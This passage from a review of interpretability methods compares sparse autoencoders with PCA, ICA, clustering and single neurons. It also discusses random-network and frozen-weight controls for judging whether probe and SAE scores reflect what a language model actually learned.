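Researchers have also found a way to use SAEs despite their imperfect reconstructions. When they trace how a model reaches an answer, they add the SAE's error back in as an extra component. If the error matters a great deal for that answer, they know the SAE has missed something important. agarriga cites this as one reason to keep improving SAEs, but admits that SAEs had not helped with agarriga's own research.

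Companies have continued to release SAEs for new models. Google released a second version of Gemma Scope in 2025. The new version combines SAEs with transcoders and covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for every layer of seven Alibaba models, nearly all of them base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. A month later, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) added SAEs, trained on public data so that others can reproduce them, for the instruction-following versions of Qwen3.

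SAE reconstructions are still far from perfect. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) tests 44 released SAEs from several of these collections. One from Gemma Scope, with about 38 latents active per token, left 23 percent of the variance unexplained, and a denser one for the same layer left 19 percent.

People in the field disagree about whether SAEs are still the default. agarriga writes that the bubble has burst, but Liu and Han still called SAEs the "dominant approach" in June 2026. They also note that publicly released SAEs cover only some open models, so anyone who wants to study a new model may have to pay to train SAEs for it.

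## Sparse autoencoders against PCA, ICA, clustering and single neurons

The main argument for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is that PCA and ICA return too few directions. That leaves open whether an SAE's directions are better than the ones PCA and ICA do return. PCA and ICA also take much less compute to run on a new model.

### What each method can find

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores two features, one along each axis. Each feature is independently active 5 percent of the time, with a strength of 1. About 90 percent of activations are then at (0, 0), 9.5 percent are at (1, 0) or (0, 1), and 0.25 percent are at (1, 1).

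PCA looks for the direction of greatest variance. The variance of each feature is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so the variance along a direction at angle θ to the first axis is

0.0475 cos²θ + 0.0475 sin²θ = 0.0475

This is the same for every angle, so PCA cannot pick out the true axes. On a real sample, it would return whichever directions happened to vary slightly more. If one feature were on more often than the other, PCA would find both axes, but only because they are perpendicular.

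ICA looks for directions along which the data look least like a bell curve. One way to measure this is excess kurtosis. If z is the position of an activation along a direction and z̄ is the average position, then

κ = mean of (z − z̄)⁴ / (mean of (z − z̄)²)² − 3

Excess kurtosis, κ, is zero for a bell curve and high when most values are close to the average and a few are far from it. Along a true axis, κ is about 15. At an angle θ from that axis, it is 15 × (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which falls to 7.5 at 45 degrees. A method that maximizes kurtosis will therefore find the true axes.

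If three such features lie in the same two dimensions, 120 degrees apart, ICA can return only two directions. The kurtosis is also 7.5 at every angle, so it no longer identifies any of the three features. An SAE with three latents can represent them all. When only the first feature is on, the activation's dot products with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only the correct latent is active. The SAE makes mistakes only when two or more features are on together, which happens about 0.7 percent of the time.

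The example assumes that the network stores its concepts as sparse, independent directions. Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a real language model, so researchers have to compare the methods in other ways.

### The 2023 comparison

Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied Pythia-70M, the smaller of their two models, which has six layers and 512 numbers per activation. They scored 150 directions from each method by how well a language model could describe them. GPT-4 wrote each description from five short pieces of text that strongly activated the direction. GPT-3.5 then used that description to predict the direction's activations on ten other pieces, five that strongly activated it and five random ones.

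The SAE scored much higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but ICA, the best of them, roughly matched it by layer 4. In the final layer, the SAE had almost no advantage over any of them. Individual coordinates of the residual stream scored no better than random directions, which fits the argument that these coordinates have no special meaning.

An SAE latent turns on only above a threshold, whereas a PCA component has a positive value on a large share of all tokens. Being off most of the time could make latents easier to describe. To test this, Cunningham and colleagues ran versions of PCA and ICA that kept only the largest few components for each token, as many as the SAE typically used. The SAE kept most of its lead. The lead also remained when they scored the descriptions on random text alone, although all the scores fell.

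They also found that latents in larger SAEs were about as easy to describe as those in SAEs with fewer latents than the activation had dimensions. This is awkward for the main argument for SAEs, because the smaller SAEs' advantage over PCA and ICA can't have come from returning more directions. The larger SAEs did reconstruct the activations more accurately, so their extra latents still captured more of what the layer contained.

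The comparison with ICA was also uneven. Cunningham and colleagues ran ICA on only about four million residual-stream activations because it was slow to converge, while they typically trained SAEs on 5 to 50 million. They ran PCA on as much data as the SAEs. They had also tried many sparsity settings for the SAEs.

Their other test measured effects on the model's output. They used sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, which Pythia-410M should complete with "Bob". They recorded the model's activations on a version with Vanessa in place of Bob, copied these values into the original run a few latents at a time, and measured how close the predictions came to those for the Vanessa version. Producing the same change took fewer and smaller edits with SAE latents than with PCA components. An SAE trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage,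 so the advantage apparently came from sparsity.

The researchers did not include ICA in this second test, although it had been the SAE's closest competitor in the first. The SAEs also lost information that a full set of PCA or ICA components would keep. When the researchers replaced one layer of Pythia-70M with an SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

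### PCA in a larger benchmark

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) gave PCA a better chance in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs. They fitted PCA to 200 million activations and treated every component as a latent. Their main results are for Gemma 2 2B, a much larger model than Pythia-70M.

A language model wrote a description of each latent and then predicted which of 14 pieces of text would activate it, as a measure of how easy the latents were to describe. Latents from the Gemma Scope SAEs scored significantly higher than PCA components, neurons and residual-stream coordinates. This yes-or-no test suits latents that are usually off, whereas PCA components are nonzero on almost every token. But the 2023 check that kept only the largest PCA components suggests that this isn't the main reason for the gap.

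Another SAEBench test, sparse probing, measures how well a classifier can recognize a property of a text, such as its language or the profession in a biography, from only a few latents. For each of 35 yes-or-no tasks, Karvonen and colleagues picked the k latents whose average activation differed most between the two kinds of text, then trained a linear classifier on them. The SAEs' advantage over PCA grew substantially as k rose from one to five. All the SAEs also did much better than a classifier using the same number of residual-stream coordinates, which scored 0.65 in the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

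These results confirm that SAE latents are more useful than PCA components when someone wants to look at only a few. They don't show how SAEs compare with an ordinary linear probe, which can use the whole activation. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baselines outperform SAEs on several of their tests. They did not test ICA, the strongest of the older methods, so by early 2025 its best trial was still the one from 2023.

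### A repaired version of ICA

Liu and Han provided that trial in June 2026. They point out that the 2023 study used the ICA program from scikit-learn, a general-purpose software library, without adapting it to language models. The standard algorithm, FastICA, starts from arbitrary directions and adjusts them until they stop moving. It often fails on language-model activations. A few tokens have activations far larger than the rest, which distorts the fit. A few directions may also keep moving long after the others have settled, and under the usual rule, one such direction is enough to reject the whole layer.

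Liu and Han fixed the first problem by dividing each activation by its length before running ICA. To fix the second, they accepted a layer if 95 percent of its components had settled, and marked the rest as unstable. They applied both changes to GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, using a million activations per layer.

| | Layers accepted under the usual rule | Layers accepted under either rule |
|---|---|---|
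| Original activations | 2 | 6 |
| Activations divided by their length | 8 | 10 |

Most of the improvement is real, since dividing by length raised the number of passing layers from 2 to 8 under the same standard. The last two layers passed only because the standard became easier. When a layer still failed, Liu and Han halved the number of components and tried again.

They tested the repaired ICA on GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base with two SAEBench tests. In sparse probing, ICA was competitive with publicly released SAEs on all three models, and it consistently beat PCA and ITDA, a method that builds a sparse dictionary with little training. On one layer of Gemma, ICA also scored above the smaller dictionaries from Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones so that the first few latents have to capture broad concepts.

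The other test, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether removing a few components affects one concept without affecting others. Researchers train a probe for each class, such as world news or sports, then set the components most associated with one class to zero. The score is the fall in the probe's accuracy for that class minus the average fall for the others. If removing ten components lowered accuracy on world news by 20 percentage points and on the other topics by an average of 3, the score would be 17 points.

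ICA did better than the public SAEs on this test when Liu and Han removed a small or medium number of components. With larger numbers, the SAEs caught up and sometimes did better than ICA. An SAE has many more latents than ICA has components, so removing the same number takes out a smaller share of what the SAE represents.

Dictionary size may explain part of ICA's success here. A large SAE often splits a broad concept into several narrow latents, so removing a few of them leaves much of the concept in place. Karvonen and colleagues found that most kinds of SAE got worse at separating concepts as they grew, while Matryoshka SAEs generally did not. Liu and Han used Matryoshka SAEs only in the probing test, so it is unclear whether ICA would have kept its lead against them. Liu and Han also warn against relying on the perturbation score alone because it can be sensitive to the benchmark's settings.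 Karvonen and colleagues got higher scores from SAEs trained on a random network than on a real one, though they caution that scores from different networks are hard to compare.

### What people saw in the ICA components

Liu and Han also tested whether people could interpret the components. They randomly sampled 50 from each model, excluding any that had not converged. Expert annotators read the text that activated each component most strongly, then wrote new sentences to test their guesses about what it represented. The annotators labeled 142 of the 150 components, 127 with high confidence.

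One component in GPT-2 responded to the word "after", and another to the language of video games. The second was highly active in a sentence about a tank and healers being overwhelmed by damage, but not in a matching sentence about a manager and an overworked team. Some components depended on much more context, such as one in Gemma that responded when a text referred back to one of two alternatives it had just introduced.

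A second expert then checked the 127 confident labels against new test sentences and found 121 supported and the other six partly supported. This is good evidence that the components are more than statistical artifacts, although the second expert knew the original labels. The audit included no SAE latents, PCA components or random directions, so it doesn't show whether ICA components are easier or harder to understand than these alternatives.

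ICA and SAEs find partly different features. Liu and Han matched each ICA component with the most similar direction in a public SAE for the same layer, and most matches were only moderately close. The component for "after" had a cosine similarity of 0.44 with its nearest SAE latent (1 would mean identical directions), and that latent was the most active one on the component's top example. Other components had no close match. In a sample sentence about a bank, the SAE latents mostly responded to single words, while some ICA components stayed active across related words such as "deposit", "check" and "cash".

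Liu and Han present ICA as a complement to SAEs, not a replacement. They suggest running ICA first to find promising layers, then training an SAE where a more detailed dictionary is worth the extra training. They ran ICA on a million activations per layer, whereas each SAE in Gemma Scope needed between 4 and 16 billion training tokens. However, their largest models had only about two billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the repairs work on larger ones.

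In both studies, the researchers put more work into the method they were proposing. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted their SAEs and used a standard ICA program, while Liu and Han repaired ICA and used publicly released SAEs without changing them. Similarly, in recommender research, many of the best scores came from a method's own inventors.

There is a reasonable case that SAEs deserved to become standard on the narrower question of how easily people or models can describe the directions. They beat PCA before they became standard and again in a larger test afterwards. Their lead over ICA is less certain. Liu and Han did not repeat the automated description test from 2023, so we don't know whether the repaired version of ICA would close the gap in the early layers. For sparse probing, ICA's results suggest that researchers could have had much of the benefit of SAEs with a small fraction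 of the compute.

### Clustering

Clustering is an even simpler alternative. The k-means algorithm chooses K points in activation space, called centroids, and replaces each activation x with the nearest one. It looks for the centroids that minimize

Σ ‖x − nearest centroid‖²

Clustering is like an SAE that can use only one latent at a time, always at the same strength, so it cannot represent an activation as a combination of concepts.

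In a weekend experiment, one interpretability researcher ran k-means on two layers of Pythia-70M, with about as many centroids as public SAEs for those layers had latents. It explained 72 to 87 percent of the variance, about as much as some basic SAEs, though better SAEs often exceeded 90 percent. Running PCA before the clustering, which lets the method use more numbers per activation, did roughly as well as basic SAEs. Another researcher's k-means on GPT-2 explained about 87 percent, compared with about 95 percent for an SAE that used 32 latents at a time.

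The two-feature example shows why clustering can score so well. With three centroids, near (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), k-means explains 97.5 percent of the variance. Adding a fourth at (1, 1) raises this to 100 percent. But nothing in the result shows that the fourth centroid is a combination of the two features. Twenty independent features would have 2²⁰ combinations, so clustering would need about a million centroids to cover what an SAE could describe with 20 latents.

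A high explained variance is therefore weak evidence that a network builds its activations from sparse features, because a method that doesn't assume sparse features can also score highly. The experiment is not evidence against SAEs, since the better ones reconstructed activations more accurately. The researcher only briefly checked whether the clusters were meaningful, though many seemed to group related words or contexts. The SAEs were also fairly small, with about 4,000 or 16,000 latents.

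Reconstruction is a poor guide even for choosing between SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than the best alternatives but were substantially better at separating concepts. A researcher choosing by explained variance alone would have rejected them, even though they did best on several of the more practical tests.

### Single neurons

Neurons were the first baseline that SAEs beat, and they seemed the least promising because many of them respond to several unrelated things. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons work much better for another task, finding the set of model parts that produces a particular behaviour (a circuit). Researchers had come to prefer SAE latents for this task, partly because neuron circuits seemed to need far too many neurons.

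Arora and colleagues attribute the poor results to two choices in earlier comparisons. The first was which numbers to treat as neurons. Each transformer layer contains a small network called an MLP, which turns the residual stream into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and then mixes them to produce its output. Earlier circuit studies used this output as their neuron baseline. The numbers before mixing are a more natural choice because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Using them made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

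The second choice was how to decide which neurons mattered. Most studies used a version of integrated gradients, the saliency-map method, which can be noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP. For a given input, RelP treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number, so a single backward pass is enough to estimate every neuron's effect.

They tested the circuits on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model sees a phrase such as "The secretaries near the cars" and has to prefer "have" to "has". Let m be the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs. To test a circuit C, the researchers fixed every neuron outside it at its average activation and computed

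faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with all its neurons fixed at their averages. If m is 4 for the full model, 0.5 with everything fixed and 3.8 for the circuit, then faithfulness is 3.3 / 3.5, or about 0.94. They also ran the reverse test, fixing only the neurons in the circuit, which should destroy the behaviour.

About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, matching circuits made of SAE latents from the same part of the model. With integrated gradients, neurons still did somewhat worse than the SAE latents, so both changes were necessary. Neurons were also competitive with Gemma Scope's SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

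Neurons have some practical advantages over latents. They come with the model, so they need no extra training, and they are part of its computation, so there is no reconstruction error to add back in.

Arora and colleagues also repeated a well-known Anthropic experiment that had used transcoders. They asked a version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and traced 257 neurons that contributed to the answer. They picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the activations of any group except the one for the general idea of a state altered the model's top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting one neuron was enough to make the model answer with the state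 instead of its capital.

These results are compatible with the earlier finding that neurons are hard to describe. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things across all kinds of text may have only one role in sentences about verbs or capitals. The researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand for their clear descriptions, so the rest of the circuit may be much harder to interpret. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The agreement test uses sentences built from four simple templates, and circuits for more complicated behaviour might give a different result.

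Even so, the comparison means that finding small circuits is no longer enough to show an advantage for SAEs in circuit research, at least on tasks like these. Arora and colleagues want every new sparse-dictionary method to be compared with neurons as a baseline. They note that Anthropic's 2025 paper on tracing circuits compared its transcoders only with neurons selected for being highly active, and did not run the same tracing algorithm on neurons.

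## Untrained networks and random directions as controls

Even when one method beats another, both scores may reflect something other than what the network learned. Random controls test for this. Researchers who use probes faced the problem first, and their experience explains much of what later happened with sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

### Probes on untrained networks

By 2018, researchers had trained probes on many language networks and concluded that the networks learned grammar. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, tested how much of the probes' success required a trained network. They used LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. They trained some on tasks such as translation and predicting the next word, and left others at their random starting weights. They then trained a probe, a small neural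 network rather than a linear classifier, to predict each word's part of speech from the LSTM's activations.

The probe tagged 97 percent of words correctly using the best trained LSTM and 94 percent using an untrained one. Always choosing a word's most common tag gave 90 percent. On a harder task with 1,327 grammatical tags, the three scores were 93, 85 and 72 percent. The untrained LSTMs also did better than LSTMs trained to reproduce their own input.

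An untrained network can do this because its random weights still turn each sequence of words into a distinctive vector. With enough labelled examples, a probe can memorize which tags go with which words and neighbours. Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by cutting the probe's training data to 1 percent. Accuracy on parts of speech fell to about 75 percent with an untrained LSTM, but only to 95 percent with the best trained one. They also trained probes to name a neighbouring word, and these did better with untrained LSTMs than with any trained one. The trained LSTMs had therefore learned some grammar, but a probe accuracy of 97 percent was weak evidence of it, because probes on untrained LSTMs could reach 94 percent.

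### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured a probe's ability to memorize more directly. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. They call this a control task, and define

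selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe trained on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, scored 97.2 percent on real parts of speech and 71.2 percent on random tags. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. This probe could memorize random tags almost as well as it predicted real ones, so its slightly higher accuracy may have nothing to do with ELMo.

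Hewitt and Liang found that many probes were larger than necessary. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to regularize probes, but it did not reliably help.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The table gives both measures for parts of speech, in percentage points. The untrained layer has random weights but receives ELMo's word vectors.

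| Activations | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | Hidden layer: accuracy | Hidden layer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Probes are about as accurate on ELMo's second layer as on an untrained layer. But they are worse at memorizing words from the second layer, so Hewitt and Liang conclude that more of their accuracy there must come from what ELMo learned about grammar.

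### How probing practice changed

Other researchers accepted the need for controls but criticized this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language but always has the same tag in the control task, so pure memorization is the best strategy for that task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes ran on a random model. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, which makes selectivity harder to interpret.

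*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to studies from 2015, so controls with random networks came about three years later. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words better than properties of whole sentences. He also describes newer checks, including scores that penalize complicated probes and experiments that alter the activations to see whether the model uses the property. In one study, he and colleagues trained models on data in which a property never varied, so the models did not need it. Probes could still learn to predict that property from the models' activations.

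Controls are now a normal part of probing research. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents control tasks as a baseline for probes. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a consensus that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only relative to a stated control. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes on a yes-or-no task were almost 100 percent accurate, while control probes trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50 percent.

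Researchers also design controls for a specific shortcut that a probe might take. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which activations lead to success on a task. Success rates vary with an activation's position in the text, so a probe could do well by recognizing the position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled only among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

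The controls thus changed how researchers use probes but did not discredit them. They also strengthened the case for linear probes, the simplest kind, which were nearly as accurate as larger probes at identifying parts of speech and much more selective. Larger probes were more accurate on a harder task, identifying which word each word in a sentence depends on, even after Hewitt and Liang tuned them for selectivity.

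### Sparse autoencoders on randomized transformers

SAEs also had an early random control in 2023, when Bricken and colleagues found that automated interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on larger models and got a different result in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They first released the paper in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

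They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomized copies of the same models. In one copy, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model. A third copy had Pythia's weights from before training. They also fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so two occurrences of the same word got unrelated vectors.

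For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents and had a language model describe them. They then gave the model passages with some tokens marked, and it used the description to classify whether the marks showed where the latent was active. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomized networks overlapped, while the control with inconsistent token vectors scored near chance. Explained variance was also often similar for the trained and randomized networks. The gap in interpretability was wider in the smallest models, which fits the earlier result from Bricken and colleagues.

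One possible reason is that a random network preserves sparse structure already present in its input. If a layer multiplies its input by a random matrix W, then

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … becomes Wx = a₁(Wf₁) + a₂(Wf₂) + …

The strengths stay the same when the directions change, so an SAE can still separate the components. Transformer layers are not linear, but in experiments on artificial data and word vectors, Heap and colleagues found signs that small random networks keep this structure or make it sparser. They do not determine which explanation accounts for the results on transformers.

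The latents themselves were different. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on one token of the vocabulary. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the randomized models it was usually lower and did not rise in this way, because many latents responded to only one or a few tokens.

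A latent that responds only to the word "after" is easy to describe, so it gets a high interpretability score whether or not the network has learned anything. Zhang and Bowman had found a similar problem with probes, which did well on untrained LSTMs by recognizing individual words.

Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score can't establish that SAEs learn more from a trained transformer than from a random one. They still think some latents from trained models clearly reflect learned computation. They call the entropy measure preliminary, and they tested only one family of models. In an earlier study by other researchers, SAEs recovered considerably more structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because many of its concepts, such as rare words, are already sparse in the input.

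### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs in two other ways in 2026. They first built artificial activations from known features to see whether SAEs could find those features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was a sum of about 20 of them. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and set it to use about 20 at once, to match how the data was built. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

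They tested four designs. TopK keeps the k largest latents for each activation. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some activations can use more latents than others. The other two were Matryoshka and JumpReLU, the design used in Gemma Scope.

In the more realistic version of the test, some features were thousands of times more common than others. TopK recovered 43 percent of the 3,200 features, while BatchTopK recovered 297, or 9 percent, and JumpReLU recovered 225, or 7 percent. BatchTopK and JumpReLU both explained 71 percent of the variance, and almost all the features they found were among the most common. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered three features each and Matryoshka only about one.

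In the abstract of the first version, Korznikov and colleagues wrote that SAEs recover 9 percent of true features and "fail at their core task". In the version accepted at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, they wrote that three of the four designs recover 7 to 9 percent. The data support only the narrower claim. TopK's success shows that the features were recoverable, at least when they were equally common, and that the choice of design can greatly affect recovery.

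These results look worse than those in Conjecture's 2022 report, where SAEs recovered nearly all the true directions. But Conjecture used only two directions per dimension, while Korznikov and colleagues used 32, to match the ratio of latents to dimensions in their SAEs for real models.

The same ratio does not make the test equally hard, however. Suppose k features are active at strength 1, and the encoder measures each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with its true direction. Random directions in n dimensions overlap slightly, which adds noise to every reading with a standard deviation of about

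√(k/n)

In the artificial data, the noise is √(20/100), or 0.45. About 40 inactive features would have readings above 1, along with about half of the 20 active ones. In Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions, the noise would be 0.26. About five inactive features would have readings above 1, compared with about 80 active ones. If Gemma's concepts were random directions, they would therefore be much easier to tell apart than those in the artificial test.

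Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, another team's artificial dataset with correlated features. TopK's latents again came closest to the true features, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the sparsity setting, compared with 0.31 to 0.50 for the other designs. The other designs still explained 77 to 89 percent of the variance, so an SAE can evidently reconstruct activations well with the wrong directions.

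### Freezing parts of a sparse autoencoder

For their second test, Korznikov and colleagues used activations from real language models and held parts of the SAE at random values. Heap and colleagues had randomized the network and trained the SAE normally. Here the network was fully trained, and the question was how much the SAE gained from its own training. They made three variants:

- The frozen decoder gives every latent a random direction that never changes. The encoder still learns when each latent should be active.
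- The frozen encoder fixes the random weights that determine which inputs activate each latent. The SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and lets each one move, as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stays at or above 0.8.

The researchers trained all the variants on 500 million tokens and compared them with normal SAEs. The table gives the main results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 active latents per token. The probing scores come from SAEBench's sparse probing test, using the best one or five latents. For editing, they copied latent values from one word to another to change a single fact. For example, changing "Paris is in France" to "Paris is in Japan" should not change the language that people in Paris speak.

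| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| BatchTopK, soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| BatchTopK, frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| BatchTopK, frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU, fully trained | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| JumpReLU, soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
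| JumpReLU, frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| JumpReLU, frozen encoder | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

They also tested how well GPT-4o-mini's descriptions of 200 latents predicted which passages would activate them. The fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30 percent of its latents scoring above 0.7. Some of its latents were still easy to recognize, including one that responded to the names of sports teams.

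According to the paper's abstract, the random baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. No single baseline variant achieved all three scores. The soft-frozen decoder produced the interpretability and editing scores but scored only 0.66 in probing. The frozen decoder produced the probing score but scored only 0.55 in editing.

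The frozen decoder was only partly random. For the results in the table, Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as Gemma's activations, so the directions tended to lie closer to those in which the activations vary most. When they drew the directions uniformly, explained variance for BatchTopK fell from 0.57 to 0.43.

### How random the soft-frozen directions are

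The soft-frozen decoder has the strongest results, so much depends on how little it can learn. Korznikov and colleagues describe the changes it allows as "vanishingly small". But a unit vector d that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting direction r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is a unit vector perpendicular to r, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can choose u freely. If u is close to one of the network's real concepts, the latent's direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that concept.

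Chance alone gives far less. Among m random directions in n dimensions, the best match for a given direction has a cosine similarity of roughly

√(2 ln m / n)

For 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions, this is about 0.1. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore align its latents with real concepts about six times as closely as the best random direction.

When latents are added together, their random parts can also partly cancel. Take ten latents with unrelated starting directions that all learn the same u. When they are equally active, their learned parts add up to 10 × 0.6 = 6, while their random parts add up to only about √10 × 0.8 ≈ 2.5. The sum has a cosine similarity of about 0.92 with u, compared with 0.6 for each latent alone.

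A soft-frozen latent can match a given concept exactly only if its random starting direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that concept. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent starting that close is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out an exact match between a single latent and a concept, but a looser match or a combination of latents may be enough for a good score. The researchers based the 0.8 limit on the training of a normal JumpReLU SAE. After 10 percent of its training, the SAE explained 82 percent of the variance, compared with 86 percent at the end, and most of its directions still had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with their starting points. This suggests that SAEs can reconstruct well before their directions have moved far, but a movement of that size is large enough for an SAE to learn a good deal.

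Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Both decoder variants train their encoders normally, so only the frozen encoder tests whether random activation patterns can do as well as learned ones. It had the lowest scores for interpretability and single-latent probing.

### Which scores reflect training

The strictly frozen variants are better random controls, and they did clearly worse on several measures. On layer 12, they explained between 48 and 61 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for the trained SAEs. They also fell behind the trained SAEs when the classifier could use five latents. The results were similar in a later layer of Gemma and in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. SAEs therefore do learn something about the network's activations from training.

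Single-latent probing is a weaker test of this. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will by luck match a property such as a news article's topic, much as some spots in the dead salmon's brain seemed to respond to photographs. The frozen decoder came within 0.03 of the trained BatchTopK SAE on layer 12, but the gap was 0.08 on the later layer.

The editing score needs its own control because an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. The score averages how often the chosen fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. One frozen SAE for Llama failed completely, explaining none of the variance and scoring 0.50 in probing, yet its editing score was 0.485. Trained SAEs for the same layer scored only about 0.53, so the test could hardly distinguish any of the variants there. On layer 12 of Gemma, trained SAEs reached 0.72, while the frozen decoder scored 0.55, much closer to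 the 0.5 expected from an edit that does nothing.

The soft-frozen results are still a serious problem for the interpretability and editing scores, because they show that an SAE can score about as well as a fully trained one when every latent's direction is mostly random. A researcher therefore can't use those scores to argue that the directions are the network's own. The first version of the paper concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The ICML abstract makes a weaker claim, that current metrics are insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. This fits the evidence better and is close to what Heap and colleagues concluded.

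Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen variants alongside any new SAE design and comparing them on each metric separately. This would require much more compute than shuffling the labels for a probe, since each SAE in their study took about 12 hours to train on one GPU.

### Disagreement between trained SAEs

If SAEs find a network's own concepts, two SAEs trained on the same layer should find mostly the same ones. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how the overlap depends on the amount of training data. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million, pairing each latent in one SAE with a single latent in the other so that the directions matched as closely as possible overall.

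For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2 percent of latents met a strict standard for a match after 5 million training tokens, and 29 percent did after 50 million. Yet the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as those trained on 500 million, and their interpretability scores were sometimes higher. These scores therefore give little indication of whether a second SAE would contain the same latents.

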